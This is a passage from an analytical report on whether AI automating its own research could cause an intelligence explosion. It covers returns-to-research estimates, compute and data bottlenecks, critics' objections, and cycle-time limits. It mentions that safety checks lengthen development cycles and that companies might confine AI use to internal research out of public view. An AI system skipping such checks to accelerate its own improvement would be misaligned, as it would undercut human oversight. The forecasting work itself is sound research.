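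Tan and colleagues got a more positive result. After one round of improvement, they let their system revise its own method for choosing changes, then compared the revised method with the original from the same starting point. In the second round, the revised method gained 7.2 points and the original 4.9. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. These figures exclude the resources used to revise the method, which the team counted separately, and cover only coding and science questions with definite answers. The gains also shrank from round to round with both methods, so a system's progress can slow even as it gets better at improving itself.

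## Whether gains outrun diminishing returns

In a fully automated loop, better AI also means a larger research workforce. Progress speeds up if that workforce grows fast enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research raises the productivity of an economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain how researchers have since used it for single technologies, including software. Applied to AI research, it is:

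increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The duplication exponent, λ, accounts for overlap in researchers' work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6).

The fishing-out exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

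growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose β is 0.5. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate that a fixed human staff can achieve falls by a factor of about 1.4 (2^0.5), so each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The workforce is then proportional to computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency. Replacing L with C × A gives:

increase in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

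growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, only A changes. When λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates without more chips or people. When λ is smaller than β, progress slows. When they are equal, growth is exponential. Economists usually express this with the returns to research, r = λ/β, so acceleration requires r above 1.

Ord instead uses r for the exponent on A. This exponent passes 1 when λ/β does, but the two values can differ elsewhere. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1, so Ord's values of r are not comparable with those of other writers.

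Forethought explains the condition without exponents, using an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. The pace stays the same if the next doubling takes four papers, twice as many as the first, because two AIs write those in two months.

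All this assumes that developers use greater efficiency to run more copies of the same AI, but they could instead train a more capable one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for that case, but only by assuming that research capacity rises in proportion to efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

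### Two cases

A small difference between λ and β has little effect at first but a very large one later. The table compares two cases after the software's efficiency has doubled ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level.

| After ten doublings | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the research workforce | 64 times as high | 16 times as high |
| Difficulty of the next doubling | 32 times as high | 32 times as high |
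| Time the next doubling takes | half as long as the first | twice as long as the first |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, ten take about seven and a half months, and infinitely many fit within 15 months. No real process could follow the equation that far, partly because, as Ord points out, the time for each trip around the loop cannot shrink to zero.

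In the second case, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. In this kind of model, diminishing returns alone can slow progress but never stop it. Even so, if the first doubling takes a month, nine fit into the first year, which makes the software about 500 times as efficient. An r below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration but still allows a year of extremely rapid change.

The difference between λ and β determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, so this rate can vary even when r is the same. In the second case, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. If λ were 1 and β were 1.25, r would still be 0.8, but each doubling would take 19% longer than the last.

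### Estimates of r

If efficiency and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the workforce. In the Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this shortcut to computer algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm has become about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees have grown by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, though they consider the assumptions behind it questionable.

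The shortcut's estimate of r can be far off. The open-source chess program Stockfish became about 55% more efficient a year between 2013 and 2024, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the full record, they found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r only about 0.8. They also made rougher estimates for four other fields.

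| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving logic puzzles with many yes-or-no conditions | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Chess | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |

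Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but they rest on little data. For each of those four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The highest estimate, for logic puzzles, relies on a sentence in a paper's abstract saying that better algorithms have helped at least as much as better hardware.

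Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency, and it is the only field with a central estimate below 1. But research effort in chess is measured by the number of tests, not the number of people. Eth and Davidson also consider chess less relevant to the most advanced AI than computer vision.

Later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The highest estimate is for language models, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two areas include values below 1.

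Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is currently between about 1 and 4. They start from the estimates for software and adjust them upwards, because most of these count only gains in training efficiency. They think later refinements, such as better tools around a model, might double r, and new abilities might double it again. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case where computing power stays fixed, because past software progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing. These adjustments are informed guesses, and they are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1.

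Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if the estimates still held after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers normally duplicate some of one another's work. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about three years if it were 0.6. The value of λ is uncertain because the data constrain λ and β separately much less tightly than they constrain their ratio.

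### Why past data cannot settle the question

When research effort and efficiency grow together at steady rates, nobody can tell from the data how each affects the other. In the American economy, for example, the number of researchers and productivity rose almost in parallel from 1948 to 2014. Erdil and colleagues calculate that these 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

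Deciding whose work to count is also hard. Language models use ideas from other areas of AI, so counting only language researchers misses some of the effort behind them. Counting everyone in AI includes many people whose work was unrelated to language models. If the two groups grew at different rates, the choice changes the estimate of r.

A more serious problem is that nobody has observed AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Researchers may have found many of their improvements only because larger computers kept opening up new possibilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scales produced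 a 2,700-fold gain, while the rest made models only about 2.6 times as efficient.

If future improvements also depend on growing scale, historical estimates of r are much too high for a world with fixed computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power. With fixed computing power, they might look for and find different improvements.

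Experiments could help distinguish these possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to research teams, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

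Such experiments would also show whether labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it cannot, an r above 1 is not enough for an explosion, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Even with a good experiment, forecasts would have to extrapolate far beyond the evidence, because economists have mostly tested Jones's equation on growth of a few per cent a year, and an automated research workforce could grow a hundredfold in months or years.

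### The strength of the loop today

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies once AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, better AI raises total research effort by less. Cunningham and colleagues describe this situation with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of three of them:

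strength = r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency)

Acceleration sustains itself if this product is above 1. Under full automation, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the product equals r.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the formula by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They set r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They find that raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more efficiency. If r is 1, research effort has to grow at least as fast as efficiency for gains to keep up with diminishing returns, so each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

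They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

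Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because the staff were judging their own productivity. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Total research effort also rises less than workers' productivity, because it includes computing power as well as labour.

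But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make r about 2 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore at best weak evidence that the loop is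 not yet self-sustaining.

A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so such spurts seem likely.

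### More copies or better ones

In Jones's equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to the idea that millions of copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant researcher.

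Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks AI has already mastered. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress. If only capability improves quickly, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Acceleration sustains itself only if the returns to research are above 1 for both.

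Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and the range of task lengths in METR's tests. On these figures, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needed people each time the length of task it can complete doubles. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges for each input, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases.

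Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends heavily on how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and the four estimates that Tadepalli combines range from about 9% a year to more than a tripling each year. Used alone, the lowest estimate, from the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, would put the returns at about 0.1, and the highest would put them at about 1.4. Better measurements of how fast efficiency is improving would remove nearly half the uncertainty about the outcome.

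The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it may make acceleration look easier than it is. But it may underestimate the effect of an AI that chooses research directions better than any human, because it treats such an AI only as a more efficient worker on that task.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, who also criticised Chalmers's argument, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the growth assumptions behind this claim lack support. One of his reasons, according to the Global Priorities Institute, is that the claim of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth is extraordinary, and people should consider it very unlikely until they have many excellent reasons to believe it.

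Another reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug and agricultural research have had rapidly diminishing returns, and progress in computer chips is slowing. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

Economists who model the loop accept that ideas get harder to find, which is what β measures. But the growth of the workforce also compounds. In the first of the two cases above, ten doublings make the next one 32 times as hard, but they also raise research output 64-fold. Progress therefore need not slow just because ideas get harder to find.

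Chips are also a weaker example than they seem. The Forethought report cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of total spending on hardware research has halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for the type of chip used in AI. These figures may be somewhat too high, but they suggest that chip research had returns far above 1 even as it became much harder. These returns did not lead to runaway growth because cheaper chips did not produce more chip designers.

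Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.25 for the American economy. If AI research had the same r and λ were 1, each doubling of efficiency would take eight times as long as the last, and even full automation would bring only a short burst of progress. The case for faster growth depends on r being higher for AI software, and the estimates that suggest this have wide ranges and use poor data.

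The more growth someone predicts, the stronger the evidence needs to be. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate requires software efficiency to double about eight and a half times, to roughly 360 times its starting level. If efficiency triples every year, that is a little more than five years of ordinary progress, which hardly seems extraordinary. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, however, the speed-up would require software to become about a million times as efficient, and r would have to stay above 1 throughout that growth.

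Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect software progress to stop just above human level. They expect that training the first AI that can do all AI research will take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient. But the brain's example shows only that such an improvement may be possible, and gives little indication of how much research it would take.

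## Limits set by compute, data and human judgement

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that more AI workers always mean proportionally more research. But researchers also need experiment compute (computing power to test ideas), data to train models on, and someone who can tell which results matter. If the supply of any one of these grows much more slowly than the number of AI workers, it can slow the whole loop.

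### Many researchers, few chips

If a company gets far more AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, the elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company would increase its computing power per employee if wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

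Let L be research labour and E experiment compute, both starting at 1 and with equal weight. If the elasticity is 0.5, they replace each other poorly, and:

research output = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E)

With E fixed at 1, a hundred times as much labour multiplies output by 2 ÷ 1.01, or 1.98. Even unlimited labour can only double it. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the two inputs combine in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

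research output = √(L × E)

A hundred times as much labour then gives ten times the output, and output has no upper limit. The table shows how much output grows in these two cases and two others when experiment compute is fixed.

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 6 times | 10 times | 30 times |
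| 1,000 times | 2 times | 10 times | 32 times | 270 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | No ceiling | No ceiling |

A ceiling on research output matters because ideas keep getting harder to find. Near the ceiling, extra AI workers add almost nothing and progress slows, however high r is. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that acceleration could then last only if the fishing-out exponent, β, were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. They consider this implausible because even a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion.

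In the Cobb–Douglas case, research output has no ceiling, but acceleration requires a higher r. With equal weights, doubling the labour multiplies output by only 1.4, so r has to exceed 2. Most of the central estimates of r for software lie between 1 and 2.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared wages with chip rental prices and measured each company's research computing power per employee. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per person. Treating the raw quantity of computing power as the input, Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, labour could easily replace chips, and a fixed supply of chips would not prevent an explosion.

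Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so each experiment takes more computing power as those runs grow. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

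The shift in spending from staff to computing has a different explanation under each model. If computing was getting cheaper, the shift suggests that companies were using it in place of people. If the experiments that mattered were getting more expensive, it suggests that companies paid the higher price because people could not replace those experiments.

The data are too poor to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which makes it hard to learn what happens when the number changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of its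 research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

The first result is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is low enough to imply a ceiling. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

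### Getting more from the same chips

Epoch AI has pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, with equal weights on labour and capital, unlimited labour could speed up progress only about sixfold. Tom Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that any limit below tenfold is implausible, because AI companies have options that manufacturers lack.

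Researchers can run smaller experiments and extrapolate the results. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Researchers can also choose experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight research tasks to AI models and human experts. On average, the best model needed less than half as much experiment compute as the best expert to reach the same score.

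When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. By making software more efficient, the feedback loop therefore also increases effective compute, even if the number of chips is fixed.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that efficiency gains don't allow more of them. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, yet progress did not slow. That is good evidence against a very tight limit, but it is compatible with a looser one, because AI companies also hired rapidly and the extra staff may have made up for having fewer large experiments.

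Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. Those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they describe the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. His own guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He expects the difference between those values to matter little at first, but with a thousand times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast at 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year on fixed hardware.

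### How much progress has depended on scale

Small experiments are useful only if they show what will work at full size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important innovation of the past decade, the Transformer, has a much smaller advantage in small models. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models, and it replaced an older design called the LSTM. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, its advantage is 352-fold.

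A better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold gain, which also depends on scale. These figures come from a revised version of the study, in which the total gain is about 3,360-fold, half the total in the earlier version. In a very small training run, all the innovations together might give only a 20-fold gain.

Measured efficiency can therefore rise just because training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. As training runs grow, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. The gains relative to the LSTM would stop if companies stopped adding computing power.

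Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this dependence with a formula in which T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until the company gets more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also ties better algorithms to spending on computing power. Its model rules out an explosion from software alone because it assumes this link, so it is not evidence that such an explosion is impossible.

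The largest models in the study by Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters, so its figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The study also accounts for only part of the 22,000-fold gain that a widely used estimate gives for the same period, and it leaves out reinforcement learning.

The study partly supports Davidson, because its tiny models were enough to show that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which designs to compare. A company looking for the next Transformer would have to recognise it among many ideas whose gains look equally modest in a small test.

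### If data runs short

More computing power is of limited use without good data to train on. People write new text slowly, and developers have already trained their models on much of the internet. How much a data shortage would matter depends partly on whether better algorithms can make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage would ease as the feedback loop advanced.

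Beren Millidge, by contrast, argues that most of what looks like better algorithms is really better data. Developers have removed low-quality text from their training data and paid for large numbers of purpose-made exercises. Removing bad text probably gives a one-time gain. AI can help produce more exercises, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

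Other questions can only be answered with data from the real world. A model can write many plausible accounts of how patients respond to a new drug, but training on them will not teach it how real patients respond. More AI workers could design a better trial, but someone would still have to run it.

### If judgement runs short

Research also requires deciding which problems are worth solving and which surprising results deserve attention. Suppose these decisions take up 10% of a project's time and only people can make them. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take a tenth of its original time, so the maximum speedup is 10-fold. If AI took over half of this decision-making too, the maximum would rise to 20-fold.

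The pace therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks, as in Tadepalli's model. Chan and colleagues cite indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not stop an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

Trial and error can partly replace judgement. A company that can't tell which of a hundred ideas is best can test them all, but this uses more compute, so a lack of judgement makes a chip shortage worse. Testing also requires a reliable way to score the results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, two models used their experiments only about half as well, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

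### Fast progress in only some areas

If AI improves mainly at work that computers can check, its gains may be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader abilities useful in the rest of the economy. Only the first kind has to feed back into AI research. A company's AI could therefore keep getting better at making training cheaper while remaining unreliable at managing a project or advising a client.

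In such a world, self-sustaining acceleration might produce many mathematical proofs and faster software but little extra economic growth. Narrow progress could also spread to other areas. For example, an AI used only to improve a test score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

Uneven improvement within AI research can cause a growth spurt, and a formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows how quickly it fades. If training requires two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, their computing costs add up, and cost is the inverse of efficiency, so:

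1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 2, which makes overall efficiency 1, and AI can improve only the second process. Each further 1% improvement in the second process's efficiency, A₂, then raises overall efficiency by 1% multiplied by that process's share of the total cost.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency | Gain from a further 1% improvement in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
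| 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 200 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

The first tenfold improvement in one process nearly doubles overall efficiency, and the second adds less than a tenth. The same arithmetic applies to labour and chips with an elasticity of 0.5. The spurt therefore ends unless AI or people start improving the other process. By then they have a strong reason to, because that process accounts for nearly all the remaining cost.

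A spurt can also end because a component reaches its own limit. For example, if a routine uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

Cunningham and colleagues report that current AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors had been competing. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

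### Testing and adoption in the real world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main limits lie outside the AI companies. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. Factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. It took 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around power that could be delivered anywhere.

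In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Narayanan argues that this slowness also limits AI's development. AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers need road trials to collect data for the next version. One unusual case arose when Waymo cars crowded into a car park at night and kept honking at one another.

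Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more cautious about self-improvement. In a 2025 guide to their essay, published on their site AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a 2026 conference talk, published on the same site as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said instead that the framework applies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

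He still doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly. He thinks near-term self-improvement will mostly make AI faster and more efficient, because those gains are easy to check, and will do less for creativity. His team also found that AI agents had become much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Even if a superintelligent AI designed a new drug, clinical trials might still take 10 to 15 years.

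These are good reasons to expect slow change in medicine or law, but they apply much less to AI research. An AI company can use a new model on its own work without waiting for regulators or cautious customers. Mistakes in an experiment usually do little harm, and each one produces data. In the dialogue with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra worries that companies will use AI almost entirely for AI research, training it on simulations and on their own internal work. The rest of the world might then see little change until a far more capable system appeared.

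Whether this would work depends on how well skills learned in such settings carry over to messier ones. Narayanan accepts that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against his speed limit. He also told Cotra that he would change many of his views if AI companies were already letting their systems lead teams and move large sums of money.

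## How long each cycle takes

The wait between gains matters as well as their size, as in Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were helping to improve. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the chips would be infinitely fast.

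Solomonoff's own equations modeled the number of researchers, not their speed. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x the computing power a dollar buys, and S the yearly spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1.

increase in c per year = S × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

Digital researchers make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys more of them. The human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, which is a continuous rate of decline of 0.173 per year.

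If a year's spending at the starting price buys as many AI researchers as there are human ones, c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Solomonoff considered the 11-year case realistic from about 2025, with spending of $10 million a year. He admitted that "infinity is a bit high" but thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

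In these equations, money turns into working researchers immediately, and every discovery lowers the price of computing the same day. In practice, someone has to design a better chip and a factory has to make it before the price falls.

### Why finite steps never reach infinity

Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one cycle of the loop takes. Most economic models of the loop leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Leaving it out can completely change the result.

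Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and grows, per cycle, at a rate equal to its square. If every small gain feeds back immediately, ability reaches infinity by the end of the first cycle. If gains feed back only when a cycle ends, ability rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five cycles. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability remains finite at every date.

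To reach infinity by some date, the AI would have to complete infinitely many cycles before then. Ord turns this into a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ is the gain in ability from it, then:

ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

All the cycles must take a finite total time, and their gains must add up without limit. Larger gains cannot make up for cycles that shorten too slowly.

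The roboticist Hans Moravec found part of this result earlier, in a model of machines that design their successors. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64.

Ord shows how sharp the boundary is with two examples. In the table, the first cycle takes a year and ability starts at 1.

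| | Huge gains | Tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the nth cycle, in years | 1/n | 1/n^1.01 |
| What each cycle does | Multiplies ability by 2 to the power of current ability | Adds 1/n to ability |
| Ability after four cycles, or about two years | A number with 620 digits | About 3 |
| Does it ever become infinite? | No | Yes, after about 100.6 years |

Only the process with tiny gains reaches infinity, but it would be much less alarming to live through than the other. After a century its ability would be only about 500 times the starting level, and the rest of the growth would come in the last seven months. So whether growth has a mathematical singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be. Ord makes a similar point about much milder growth, noting that AI that only made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

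### What a minimum cycle time would do

If every cycle takes at least an hour, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date, so the singularity is impossible. Growth can still be faster than any exponential if each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the last, as in the squaring example.

If the percentage gain per cycle stays the same, however, growth accelerates only while the cycles are getting shorter. A company that improves its AI by 50% per cycle makes it 1.5 times as capable in a year if a cycle takes twelve months, and about 130 times as capable if a cycle takes one month. If cycles cannot get shorter than a month, growth speeds up to about 130-fold a year and then stays at that rate. Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would accelerate as machines took over the work, settle into a very fast exponential, and then level off as the AI approached some limit.

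The time it takes for ability to double can shrink because cycles are getting shorter or because each cycle achieves more. Only shorter cycles can lead to a singularity, so doubling time is not a substitute for generation time. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training on text and later reinforcement learning.

### What sets the minimum

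Ord's examples of loops range from seconds, for changing an agent's harness, to decades, for developing a successor to the most advanced machines that print circuits onto chips. Training a new model takes months. Epoch AI found that training time for the most advanced language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and projected that companies would reach that limit around 2027.

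Companies choose the length of a training run, though, partly by weighing the cost of chips against the value of finishing early. Forethought expects them to choose much shorter runs if progress becomes so fast that a model is out of date soon after they finish training it. It is hard to say how much shorter. Each adjustment of the parameters builds on the last, so adding chips can shorten a run only up to a point.

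Experiments make each cycle longer. A company with enough chips can run a hundred of them at once, but not if each depends on the result of the one before. If finding a better design takes ten successive experiments of three days each, the work takes a month no matter how many AI researchers there are.

Developers also have to check that a new model works and is safe to use. These checks slow the loop if they must be finished before the company can use the model in its own research. If people spend two weeks on them, each cycle takes at least two weeks, even if AI does everything else instantly. Checks required only before public release need not slow the loop, because the company can already use the model internally.

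New chips take longer still, but software research can continue on the old ones. Chip production therefore limits how fast computing power grows, not how often a company can improve its software.

### Spending efficiency on shorter training

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in the Forethought report that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion, not prevent it. Suppose a company's training runs take two months, and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of three to cut the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If it did this repeatedly, training time could approach zero.

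Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this strategy delays acceleration. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where a single doubling would have been enough without retraining, acceleration takes twice as long.

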